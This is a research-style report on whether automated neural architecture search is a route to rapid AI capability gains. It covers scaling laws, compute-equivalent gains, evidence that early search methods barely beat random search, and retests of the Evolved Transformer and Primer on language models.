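# Is automated architecture search a meaningful channel for rapid capability gains?

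## What would make architecture search a fast route to more capable AI?

Automated architecture search uses an algorithm or an AI agent to design the structure of neural networks. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its architecture is the set of operations it contains and how they connect. People have designed most architectures by hand. In an automated search, a computer proposes many architectures, tests them and keeps the best.

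White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, trace automated architecture search to the late 1980s. It became popular only after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published a paper on it in 2017, and by 2022 researchers were producing hundreds of papers a year. At first, these papers were mostly about classifying images. The question of whether such a search could make AI much more capable in a short time is newer and comes from the debate over self-improving AI.

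That debate centres on a possible "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips and progress accelerates. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) frames the issue as whether better algorithms alone could cause a takeoff in a comparatively short time while total computing power stays constant. Architecture is a natural candidate for improvement because a new architecture is only new code and needs no new factory. Companies have begun to act on the wider idea. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has set up a laboratory for "redesigning the AI development process itself with AI". According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, Google DeepMind credits advances in its Gemini models to recursive self-improvement, and AI agents already control part of the computing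 resources used to develop the next models.

Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reserves the term for gains that make a system better at producing further gains. Wen finds some examples in limited settings, but no demonstration yet of reliably accelerating self-improvement. By that standard, running an optimiser repeatedly is not enough, and an architecture search counts only if the networks it finds are also better at searching.

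### What an architecture is, and what it is not

How good a model is also depends on its weights, training data, optimiser and post-training, and developers can change any of these without changing the architecture. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the operations, often billions of them. During training, the computer runs the model on examples, called the training data, measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The optimiser is the rule for making those adjustments. Post-training covers what developers do after the main training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) takes a broad view of post-training that includes fine-tuning a model to use a web browser and prompting it to reason step by step.

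Architecture search partly overlaps with hyperparameter tuning. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training starts, such as how large each update to the model's weights should be. The number of layers is a hyperparameter, but it is also part of the architecture. White and colleagues say that a search over depth and width alone, with the layout fixed, could just as well be called hyperparameter tuning.

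The simplest architecture is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to the results and passes the new list on. An MLP has no attention mechanism and keeps no memory between inputs.

The transformer, which dates from 2017, is the dominant architecture for language models. It alternates small MLPs with attention layers. An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word): a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token t is a weighted average of the values of all tokens up to that point:

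output(t) = Σ exp(q_t·k_i) v_i / Σ exp(q_t·k_i), with i running from 1 to t

A token whose key closely matches the query gets a large weight. This gives the model direct access to anything earlier in the text, but it must compare every token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of the text therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also stores more keys and values with each token.

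Linear attention removes that growth. As *Speed Always Wins* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains, it replaces exp(q·k) with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is some function applied to each list separately. The query can then come outside the sum, and the sum over past tokens becomes a running table, S_t = S_(t−1) + φ(k_t)v_t, with a second running total for the denominator. The table's size is fixed, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But the table blends the past tokens together, so the model can no longer retrieve an individual token directly.

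State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, also store past input in a fixed-size memory. Their update rule comes from dynamical systems, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time. In Mamba, the current input controls what the memory keeps and drops. These models are fast on long texts. *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (2025) describes strong results on various benchmarks but weaknesses in tasks that require precise retrieval.

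Hybrid models try to get both benefits by mixing attention layers with state-space or linear-attention layers. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model from July 2026, has three linear-attention layers for every layer of ordinary attention. Such mixtures are now common. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified 27 releases from 2026 and found that 17 combined different mechanisms, compared with none of six from 2022 and 2023. Their count is generous because it includes models that mix two kinds of attention. Of the eleven high-performing open-weight models they list, five combine linear attention with layers that can retrieve individual tokens, and all eleven keep some way to retrieve them. Tan and colleagues caution that adoption does not show which mechanism makes a model better. It does show that designers have not settled on one answer,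 so there is still something to search for.

### How a search works

The search space is the set of architectures the program can choose from. The program picks candidates, scores them and uses the scores to pick the next ones. In an evolutionary search, for instance, the program scores a batch of random candidates, discards the worst, makes small random changes to the best (such as swapping an operation or adding a connection) and scores the results. Other searches use reinforcement learning or statistical prediction. In the newest kind, an AI agent reads the earlier results and writes the code for the next design.

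White and colleagues write the goal as two nested problems:

choose a to minimise L_val(w*(a), a), where w*(a) is the w that minimises L_train(w, a)

Architecture search involves two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the weights that best fit the training data for a given architecture. The outer problem is to find the architecture that, with those weights, has the lowest error on separate validation data. Trying each architecture therefore takes a full training run, which is very expensive for a large language model.

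Developers therefore use a proxy. They train a small version of each candidate, or train each one briefly and extrapolate its training curve, or let similar candidates share one set of weights so that none needs training from scratch. They then pick the candidate that does best on the proxy and have to hope that the ranking holds at full size.

The choice of search space matters just as much. NAS-Bench-101, a standard collection for testing search methods on images, contains 423,624 architectures, while the NASNet space contains about 10^35. According to White and colleagues, a small space with many hand-picked parts makes a good network easy to find but a novel one less likely, while a large space of primitive operations allows novelty but takes longer to explore. A search for a successor to the transformer needs a large space of this kind, because only rearranging familiar parts is unlikely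 to produce one.

### How to measure a gain

Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen; lower is better. As developers spend more compute on training, loss falls along a fairly regular curve. A scaling law is a formula for that curve:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

C is the training compute in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. E is the loss no model could get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

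Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted this formula to small transformers of modern design, with E at 1.9, and found A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. Put 10^15 FLOPs into it and the loss comes to about 5.4, of which 3.5 is reducible. At 10^18 FLOPs the loss is about 3.7, of which 1.8 is reducible. A thousandfold increase in compute has not quite halved the reducible part; halving it takes a factor of roughly 1,700. (The exponent is no constant of nature. It shifts with the data and with the way the text is split into tokens.)

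Because the curve is so flat, a small drop in loss can be worth a lot of compute, which makes raw loss figures hard to judge. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers train one model with the old method and another with the new method, using the same compute C for each. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the new method's performance. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method would need five times the compute, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as five times the compute, since many techniques help only in a narrow domain.

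Their gain is a single number. Gundlach and colleagues make it a function of compute, C, because the gain from the same method can differ with scale. They call a gain scale-invariant if it is the same factor at every C, and scale-dependent if it changes. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) draws much the same distinction between compute-independent and compute-dependent advances. The compute-dependent group includes advances that make performance worse at low compute and much better at high compute.

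For example, take α = 0.093 and suppose a new method is worth exactly twice the compute at every scale. Doubling C multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.093), or about 0.94, so the method cuts reducible loss by about 6% whatever the model's size.

Now suppose that a different method raises α from 0.093 to 0.10, and that the old and new curves meet at some compute C0, where the new method has no advantage. At a million times C0, the new method's reducible loss has fallen by a factor of (10^6)^0.10, or about 4. The old method needs 10^(0.6/0.093) times C0, or about 2.8 million times C0, to achieve the same reduction, so the new method is 2.8 times as compute-efficient. In general, the gain at compute C is (C/C0)^(0.10/0.093 − 1), which keeps growing for as long as both curves hold.

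| Training compute | Gain of the constant method | Gain of the method with the higher exponent |
|---|---|---|
| C0 ÷ 1,000 | 2 | 0.6 |
| C0 | 2 | 1 |
| C0 × 1,000 | 2 | 1.7 |
| C0 × 1 million | 2 | 2.8 |
| C0 × 1 billion | 2 | 4.8 |

In the top row, below C0, the method with the better exponent performs worse, so a search that tested candidates only at that size would discard it. It overtakes the constant method only at about ten thousand times C0. We would need experiments to find out whether real architectures differ in their exponents at all.

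### Five tests for the evidence

To count as a fast route to more capable AI, architecture search has to beat a strong baseline, such as the best human design or a search that picks candidates at random, given the same tuning and compute. Against a weak baseline, the measured gain can be almost any size. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network is active for each token. The design stays fixed across the series while compute grows. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, but does not rise at all when measured against ordinary transformers, assuming a constant twofold gain over them. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, raises a similar worry about AI agents, which may find good solutions to textbook problems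 in AI training without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms at the frontier.

The gain must also persist, or ideally grow, at larger scale. Forethought puts today's large training runs at about 10^26 FLOPs, so a search that scores its candidates at 10^18 FLOPs relies on its ranking holding across eight orders of magnitude. A trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, an innovation that looks modest in a small test may prove transformative at larger scale.

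The search itself also uses compute, including on candidates that fail, and this offsets its gains. Suppose a search uses as much compute as one large training run and finds a twofold gain. The developer has then used two runs' worth of compute to get a model that the same compute would have produced without the search, so the saving begins only with the next model. Searching on tiny proxies avoids this problem if their results hold at large scale. If the best architectures can be identified only at large scale, every trial takes a lot of compute, and on a fixed stock of chips it also takes capacity away from other work. Post-training sets a demanding standard for comparison. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved benchmark performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the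 compute of the original training.

A single discovery, however good, gives a one-time gain, so rapid progress would need one discovery after another. Estimating how quickly they would have to come requires a model of feedback in AI progress. There is some reason to expect that successive gains will not simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four features of a modern transformer to older versions, three of them architectural and the fourth the learning-rate schedule. The separate measurements for each feature implied a combined gain of 3.55, but the measured combined gain was 1.33.

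Finally, the gains from architecture search would have to be large relative to other sources of progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment that crossed the model recipes of 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of the same years. At 10^19 FLOPs, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes gave 3.7, and the recipes included new optimisers as well as new architectures. These were small models, and recipes might well matter more in larger ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that data quality accounts for most software progress, with much of the measured efficiency gain coming from a few scale-dependent changes. Developers can also make progress by buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, so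 a one-off twofold gain from a better architecture would equal about six months of that growth.

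## Did early architecture search beat random search?

Early architecture search had two small standard benchmarks. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 32-by-32-pixel images that a network must sort into ten classes. Penn Treebank is a collection of English text on which a network predicts the next word. Researchers report Penn Treebank results as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 56 means the network is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 56 equally likely words, so lower is better.

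Random search, the obvious baseline for any search method, draws architectures at random from the same search space, trains them and keeps the best. On these two benchmarks, the leading methods of 2017 to 2019 beat it narrowly or not at all. Search methods did better against random search in spaces that were much larger or contained more bad architectures, and some of the networks they produced were good enough to use.

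### How the main methods worked

Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, in which a program makes choices, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that earned a high one. Their program, called the controller, was itself a small neural network, with weights θ. It wrote out an architecture a one component at a time, drawing each component at random from probabilities it had computed. The computer then trained that architecture from scratch, measured its accuracy R on validation data and adjusted the controller:

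θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(a; θ)

Here π(a; θ) is the probability the controller gave the architecture it had just written, and η is a small step size. The update raises that probability, by more when R is high, so over thousands of rounds the controller comes to favour accurate designs. According to White and colleagues, Zoph and Le ran this on 800 GPUs for two weeks, or 11,200 GPU-days.

NASNet, from 2018, kept the controller but narrowed the search to two small blocks, or cells, because the best hand-designed image networks repeat the same block many times. One was a normal cell, and the other was a reduction cell, which halves the height and width of the image. People designed the fixed skeleton that stacked copies of the two. Cells that work on CIFAR-10 usually also work on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, once developers stack more copies and widen them.

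AmoebaNet used an evolutionary search called regularised evolution. At each step the program picks the best of a few randomly chosen architectures, trains a slightly changed copy of it, and removes the oldest architecture in the population rather than the worst. An architecture therefore cannot stay in the population for ever because of a lucky score.

All three methods trained every candidate separately. ENAS, also from 2018, avoided this by sharing weights between candidates. It builds one large network that contains every candidate, and candidates that use the same operation in the same place share the weights there. A controller picks a candidate, and ENAS scores it using the shared weights without further training.

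DARTS removed the controller too. On each connection within a cell, it runs all the candidate operations at once and blends their outputs:

output(x) = Σ p_o · o(x), where p_o = exp(A_o) / Σ exp(A_o′)

Each o is a candidate operation, such as a convolution (a small filter that slides over the image) or no connection. The numbers A_o set the blend. Because they vary continuously, they can be adjusted by gradient descent, like ordinary weights. DARTS alternates between changing the weights to reduce the training loss and changing the A_o to reduce the validation loss. An exact method would require retraining the weights to convergence after each change to the blend, but DARTS approximates this with a single training step. At the end, it keeps only the operation with the largest p_o on each connection and trains the resulting network from scratch.

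*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) collected CIFAR-10 results for these methods and two hand-designed networks.

| Network | Designed by | Test error | Parameters (millions) | Search cost (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake | People | 2.56% | 26.2 | – |
| PyramidNet | People | 2.31% | 26 | – |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2.65% | 3.3 | 2,000 |
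| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 2.55% | 2.8 | 3,150 |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning, shared weights | 2.89% | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| DARTS | Gradient descent | 2.76% | 3.3 | 5 |

The compute needed for a search fell by a factor of several hundred or more within about two years, with little loss of accuracy. The searched networks also came close to the accuracy of the hand-designed ones with roughly a sixth to a ninth of the parameters. But people had designed the search spaces, and the table doesn't show how much the search contributed to these results and how much the space did.

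### Comparisons with random choice

Random sampling and random search are different baselines. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, define random sampling as drawing one architecture and returning it, so its expected performance is the average across the search space. Random search is harder to beat because it draws many architectures and returns the best.

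The ENAS paper compared its result with only one random architecture, and the DARTS paper with only 8 on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar later gave random search about the same compute as DARTS and stopped training poor candidates early. They trained every architecture for one epoch (one pass through the data), gave the top quarter four times as much training, and so on up to 300 epochs. On Penn Treebank, this covered more than 300 architectures in 2 GPU-days, and the best reached a perplexity of 56.4. The published figure for ENAS was 56.3, but the ENAS architecture scored a worse 58.6 when retrained with the DARTS code. DARTS reached 55.7 in its own paper and 55.9 in a rerun.

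They then combined random search with weight sharing. They trained one set of shared weights on randomly drawn architectures, used those weights to score 2,000 more architectures, and trained the top one from scratch. The best of four such runs scored 55.5, slightly better than DARTS, with less compute. On CIFAR-10, DARTS did better, with an average error of 2.78% in their rerun, against 2.85% for random search with shared weights and 3.03% for random search with early stopping. But its lead over random search with shared weights amounts to only seven of the 10,000 test images.

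Hand-designed networks were competitive with searched ones on the text benchmark. Zoph and Le's searched cell had a perplexity of 64.0. An LSTM, a design from the 1990s, did better, at 57.3, with a similar number of parameters and a newer way of preventing overfitting. Tuning that LSTM's hyperparameters for 13 GPU-days brought it to 56.3, equal to the published ENAS result. Another LSTM, with a different output layer, reached 54.4, beating every searched cell in the comparison, though Li and Talwalkar expected that their own cell would improve with that output layer.

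In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Yu, Sciuto and colleagues used the easier baseline. They ran ENAS, DARTS and a third method, NAO, ten times each from different random starting points, and compared the winners with ten single random architectures trained identically. On Penn Treebank, the random architectures averaged a validation perplexity of 60.1. ENAS did slightly better at 59.9, while DARTS and NAO did worse at 60.6 and 62.0. On CIFAR-10, all three methods beat the random architectures, by less than half a percentage point. Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods are no better than random. That is a little too strong for CIFAR-10, where their own statistical tests suggest that the advantage of ENAS and NAO is unlikely to be due to chance.

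The broadest comparison came from Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*. They took eight search methods and five image datasets. For each pair they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same space, trained all sixteen in the same way and calculated the relative improvement:

RI = 100 × (Acc_search − Acc_random) / Acc_random

In 13 of the 40 pairs, the method did worse than the average random architecture. The improvement ranged from −3.44% for ENAS to +2.87% for StacNAS, a DARTS variant, both on CIFAR-100. Only P-DARTS beat the random average on all five datasets, and never by more than 1.2%. Researchers had tuned most of these methods on CIFAR-10, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the settings did not carry over to other data.

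### Why the gains shrink

Random search is stronger than it sounds. White and colleagues give the rule that the best of k random architectures lies, on average, in the top 100/k per cent of the search space. To see why, give every architecture a number x between 0 and 1, the share of the space that is better than it. A random draw is equally likely to have any x. The best of k draws is worse than some given x only if all k draws are, which happens with probability (1 − x)^k. The average x of the best draw is the area under that curve:

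∫ (1 − x)^k dx, from 0 to 1, = 1/(k + 1)

For any sizeable k this is very nearly 1/k. With 300 draws the best one lies on average in the top 0.33%, and with 700 draws in the top 0.14%. The size of the space does not enter the formula, so 700 draws do as well, in percentile terms, among 10^18 architectures as among half a million. (The rule assumes that the computer can tell which draw is best. Scores from early stopping are only approximate, so the true figure is somewhat worse.)

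In the popular search spaces, no architecture was far better than the rest, so one at a high percentile was also close to the best in accuracy. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. The worst reached 96.18% accuracy and the best 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The published DARTS result, 97.24%, is within one standard deviation of that mean. They also built a deliberately worse space by replacing the efficient operations with plain, wasteful ones, and the average fell by only 0.18 points. Most of the accuracy came from the skeleton and the layout of the cell, which people had designed, and a search algorithm could add little because nearly every architecture in the space was already good.

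Unequal training made the published gains look larger than they were. Yang and colleagues trained eight random DARTS-space architectures with a basic recipe, then added tricks from recent papers, such as longer training, altered copies of the images and more channels. The fullest recipe raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points over the simplest, while the largest gain from search that they measured on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the full recipe, one of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result at the time. Adding channels widens the network, so it is arguably a change of architecture, but not one that the search made. A paper that introduces a new search method together with a better recipe can therefore report a record to which the search contributed almost nothing.

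The scores that guide the search are also noisy. Li and Talwalkar trained four architectures from separate DARTS runs for 100 epochs and then for 600. The one that ranked first at 100 epochs was last at 600. Scores from weight sharing are even noisier. Yu and colleagues compared rankings from shared weights with the true rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. In a space of 32 recurrent cells, where they could train every cell properly, the average τ was about zero. On NAS-Bench-101, τ was 0.195, which means the shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

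Yu and colleagues also measured how much weight sharing hurt the search. On NAS-Bench-101 with shared weights, ENAS had a 7% chance of beating random search on the same budget, and NAO had a 62% chance. When they gave both algorithms the true accuracy of each candidate instead, the chances rose to 90% and 92%. So the algorithms could learn from good information, but weight sharing saved compute by giving them less accurate information.

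Many papers reported only one run, which is risky when the differences are this small. Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice, changing only the seed, which fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy moved by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39, enough to change the ranking (the rank correlation τ between the two runs was 0.48). Random search results also varied with the seed. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their best Penn Treebank search with new seeds, perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, which is worse than DARTS. They also checked 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at three leading conferences since 2018, and none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

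### Where search did better

NAS-Bench-101 is more varied than the DARTS space. It includes architectures that train badly or hardly at all, such as ones made only of pooling operations, which summarise neighbouring pixels. The average architecture reaches about 91% accuracy. Because the benchmark stores the accuracy of every architecture, researchers can repeat a search hundreds of times without training anything.

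Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, ran each search method 600 times. With 2,000 architectures per run, random search averaged 93.66% test accuracy and regularised evolution averaged 93.97%. The ceiling was an "oracle" that picks the architecture with the highest validation accuracy in the entire search space, which averaged 94.18%. (The single best architecture on the test images scores 94.32%, but a search cannot identify it from validation accuracy alone.) Evolution thus closed about 60% of the gap between random search and the oracle.

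"Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search" introduced a method that trains 172 random architectures, fits a small network to predict accuracy from structure, uses it to rank a large number of untrained architectures, and trains only the most promising. After training roughly 220 architectures, it matched what evolution achieved with 5,000. Li and Talwalkar had proposed a similar comparison, which judges a search method by how many times more compute random search would need for an equal result. This measure resembles the compute-equivalent gain, but it counts only compute saved during the search. That matters for rapid progress because a method can score well even if the network it finds is hardly any better. On NAS-Bench-101, a perfect search would improve on random search by at most 0.66 points.

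Search has more room to improve on random sampling in larger spaces. White and colleagues cite two 2020 studies in which random search did poorly in large, diverse spaces. Wen and colleagues tested a space of about 6.6 × 10^17 networks for ImageNet, requiring each network to process an image in about 84 milliseconds on a Pixel 1 phone. They trained 256 random architectures in one experiment and 256 in total with their predictor in another. The predictor found clearly more accurate networks at the same speed. ProxylessNAS, a search with shared weights, did about as well as the predictor. One ProxylessNAS run took about a fiftieth of the compute needed for those 256 networks, so weight sharing can work in some settings.

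The ProxylessNAS experiment is an example of hardware-aware search, where speed on a particular chip is part of the goal. Hardware-aware search was probably the most useful product of the period. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) lists the ImageNet accuracies. NASNet-A, which had no speed target, reached 74.0% with 5.3 million parameters. MnasNet, from a search for mobile networks, reached 75.2% with 3.9 million. EfficientNet-B0 reached 76.3% with 5.3 million, the same number as NASNet-A.

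EfficientNet, which Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le introduced in 2019, also came with a rule for enlarging the network, called compound scaling, which increases its depth, width and input image resolution together. This scaling leaves the wiring and operations fixed, so it is closer to hyperparameter tuning than to architecture search. The accuracies come from separate papers, so better training may explain some of the 2.3-point lead over NASNet-A. Even so, a developer who needed an accurate network for a phone could use these models, and could not have got them by drawing a few architectures at random from a huge space.

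Narrow search spaces leave little room for novel designs, so Yang and colleagues call for spaces that contain bad designs as well as good ones. A search can find larger improvements in such a space, but it also uses more of its compute on candidates that fail.

### Random search as a baseline today

Random search was still competitive in a recent test. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes AgentNAS, one of the newer systems that use AI agents, and includes a test that varied only the search algorithm, keeping the starting architecture, training recipe and evaluation the same. Regularised evolution found the best architecture on three tasks and random search on three others, including a language task. The paper attributes this to a high density of strong candidates in the search space, much as Yang and colleagues had found for DARTS seven years earlier.

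White and colleagues recommend random search as a baseline for every new method. They also recommend local search, another simple baseline, which trains every architecture that differs from the current best by one operation or connection, moves to the best of these and repeats. Shukla and colleagues still call random search a strong baseline. They report an experiment on ordinary hyperparameters that compared it with a Bayesian method, which uses past results to choose the next trial. With three hyperparameters to tune, random search reached a test accuracy of 68.5% on CIFAR-10 and the Bayesian method reached 68.1%. With five, random search reached 67.1% and the Bayesian method 65.1%.

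However, their main comparison of architecture-search methods does not include random search. It lists accuracies from papers that used different search spaces, and Lindauer and Hutter had warned that such figures cannot be compared.

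## Has automated search improved language models?

Conventional search algorithms have produced two kinds of gain for language models. The first is a lower loss for the same training compute, which is the kind that could make AI more capable quickly. Two Google searches, published in 2019 and 2021, found such gains, but the gains shrank or disappeared against stronger baselines. The second is a model that is less expensive to run at about the same quality. Many recent searches have aimed at this, and their gains are clearer.

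### The Evolved Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used an evolutionary search to look for a better transformer. The original transformer was a translation model with two halves: an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. The search built the encoder's repeating unit from six blocks and the decoder's from eight, and chose each block's inputs, operations and output sizes. This gave about 7 × 10^115 possible models.

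The researchers scored candidates on English–German translation and stopped training weak ones early. After a short training run, a candidate continued only if it beat a hurdle set at the current population's average score. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates failed at the first hurdle. The search took 979 million training steps instead of the 3.6 billion it would have needed without hurdles.

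The evolutionary search started from copies of the transformer, which proved essential. In smaller trials, searches that started this way reached an average perplexity of 4.50, against 4.75 for the transformer. Searches that started from random designs reached only 5.23, which is worse than the human-designed transformer.

The winner, the Evolved Transformer, added wide convolutions, which mix information from neighbouring tokens, to the lower part of each unit and left the upper part almost identical to the transformer's. Its lead over the transformer shrank as the models grew, from 0.7 points at 7 million parameters to 0.5 at about 60 million and 0.2 at about 210 million on BLEU, a 100-point score for how closely a translation matches human ones. So and colleagues suspected overfitting in the largest models, and the gap widened a little when they made both designs deeper.

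The search used less than 1% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) reports that it ran on 200 of Google's TPU v2 chips for 6.8 days, using 2.9 × 10^21 FLOPs. (An earlier estimate of the search's carbon emissions was 88 times too high, partly because it assumed that Google had trained the candidates at full size.) The same paper reports that the Evolved Transformer reached the transformer's translation accuracy 1.3 times faster.

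Google then used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) gives its perplexity as 10.2, against 10.7 for the largest ordinary transformer after the same number of training steps. But equal steps do not mean equal compute, because the Evolved Transformer is deeper and each step takes longer. *Primer* (2021) compared the two designs at 110 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. The Evolved Transformer completed only about two-thirds as many steps in the same time. Its compute-equivalent gain was 0.89 in a shorter comparison and 0.98 in a longer one, so it was slightly worse than the ordinary transformer. On a smaller dataset, its gain was 1.23.

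### Primer

Google's next search avoided this problem by giving every candidate the same compute and comparing perplexity at the end. A slow design completed fewer training steps, so it could win only if it learned enough from each one to compensate.

The search space was also more open. Candidates were programs made of basic operations such as addition, multiplication, maximum and convolution. Self-attention was itself built from these operations, so the search could rewrite it line by line. Random search had done well in the narrow search spaces then used for image models, but here 78% of random programs as long as the transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. So and colleagues therefore started from copies of the transformer again. They tested about 25,000 candidates for an average of 1.1 hours each on one chip, using 2.1 × 10^21 FLOPs in total.

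The winning program, Primer, contained many changes, some pointless, such as multiplying certain values by −1.12. Two simple changes gave most of the gain. The first was to the small MLPs inside the transformer, which commonly used the ReLU function, max(0, x), to replace negative numbers with zero. Primer squares the result, giving max(0, x)².

The second was a depthwise convolution after the step that computes the queries, keys and values for attention. For each number in a token's query, it computes

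q′_t = a·q_t + b·q_(t−1) + c·q_(t−2)

where the model learns a separate a, b and c for each place in the list. Keys and values get the same treatment. Each token's query, key and value therefore include a little information about the two tokens before it.

The best-known claim for Primer is that it needs 4.2 times less compute than the original T5, a Google transformer from 2019. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) repeats that figure as a speed-up over the original transformer. However, So and colleagues also trained a strengthened T5 with several improvements people had already made. All three models had about 537 million parameters.

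| Target perplexity | Original T5 (chip-hours) | Strengthened T5 (chip-hours) | Primer (chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

The original T5 needed 3.4 times as much compute as the strengthened T5 to reach a perplexity of 13.25, and the strengthened T5 needed only 1.2 times as much as Primer. To reach 12.69, the strengthened T5 needed twice as much compute as Primer. The difference grows because a model of fixed size improves more slowly the longer it trains, so the model that is behind needs more and more training to make up a small gap in perplexity. So and colleagues point out that researchers could inflate such comparisons by training the baseline for longer than necessary.

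When they instead chose the best model size for each compute budget, between 23 and 385 million parameters, the scaling curves of Primer and the transformers were roughly parallel, which implies a roughly constant compute-equivalent gain. The paper says that Primer's savings grow with scale, but along these curves only the absolute number of FLOPs saved grows, not the factor by which Primer reduces compute.

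The largest test of Primer used models with 1.9 billion parameters. With a third of the compute, Primer matched a transformer on perplexity. Across 27 language tasks, it did better on five, worse on one and about the same on the rest. The transformer lacked some of the improvements in the strengthened T5, so the threefold saving probably overstates the gain over the best human design. Even so, that one training run saved about nine times as much compute as the search used, so the compute needed for a search like this is not a major obstacle if the gain is real.

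### Retests in a shared codebase

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer, most of them designed by people. They used one codebase, the same training settings and a baseline with 223 million parameters. They tried to match each variant to the baseline in either parameter count or number of operations. They trained each variant on C4 for 524,288 steps, then fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and they trained it separately on translation. To measure noise, they ran the first eighth of the baseline's training five times, and its loss varied by only about 0.005.

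| Model | Parameters (millions) | Final loss | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 223 | 1.838 | 3.50 |
| With SwiGLU | 223 | 1.789 | 3.53 |
| With RMSNorm | 223 | 1.821 | 3.68 |
| Mixture of experts | 648 | 1.785 | 3.20 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 1.758 | 3.18 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 | 1.863 | 3.09 |
| Dynamic convolution | 257 | 2.047 | 2.65 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 2.053 | 0.88 |

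SwiGLU changes the first step of each MLP to multiply two transformed copies of the input together. RMSNorm is a simpler way to keep the numbers passing between layers at a steady size. Both lowered the loss without slowing training. The Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model. Both mixture models did well by adding parameters while using only some of them for each token. Most other changes made little difference or did harm. The Evolved Transformer had a higher loss than the ordinary transformer and trained more slowly. It was no better even at English–German translation, the task Google had used in the search that found it.

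One objection is that fixed settings favour the baseline. The Evolved Transformer, for instance, originally used a different learning-rate schedule. Narang and colleagues tested this objection on the Universal Transformer, which reuses one layer many times. They tried 25 configurations, but only two improved on the first result, and neither matched the ordinary transformer. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

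Several of the successful changes are now standard. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists SwiGLU and RMSNorm among the four parts of the usual design in models such as Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral. The other two are rotary position embeddings, which encode the order of tokens, and grouped-query attention, which saves memory. Mixture of experts is common in large models such as DeepSeek-V3. People designed these parts, with the partial exception of SwiGLU. The "Swi" stands for Swish, a function that Google researchers found by automated search in 2017, although others had already proposed essentially the same function.

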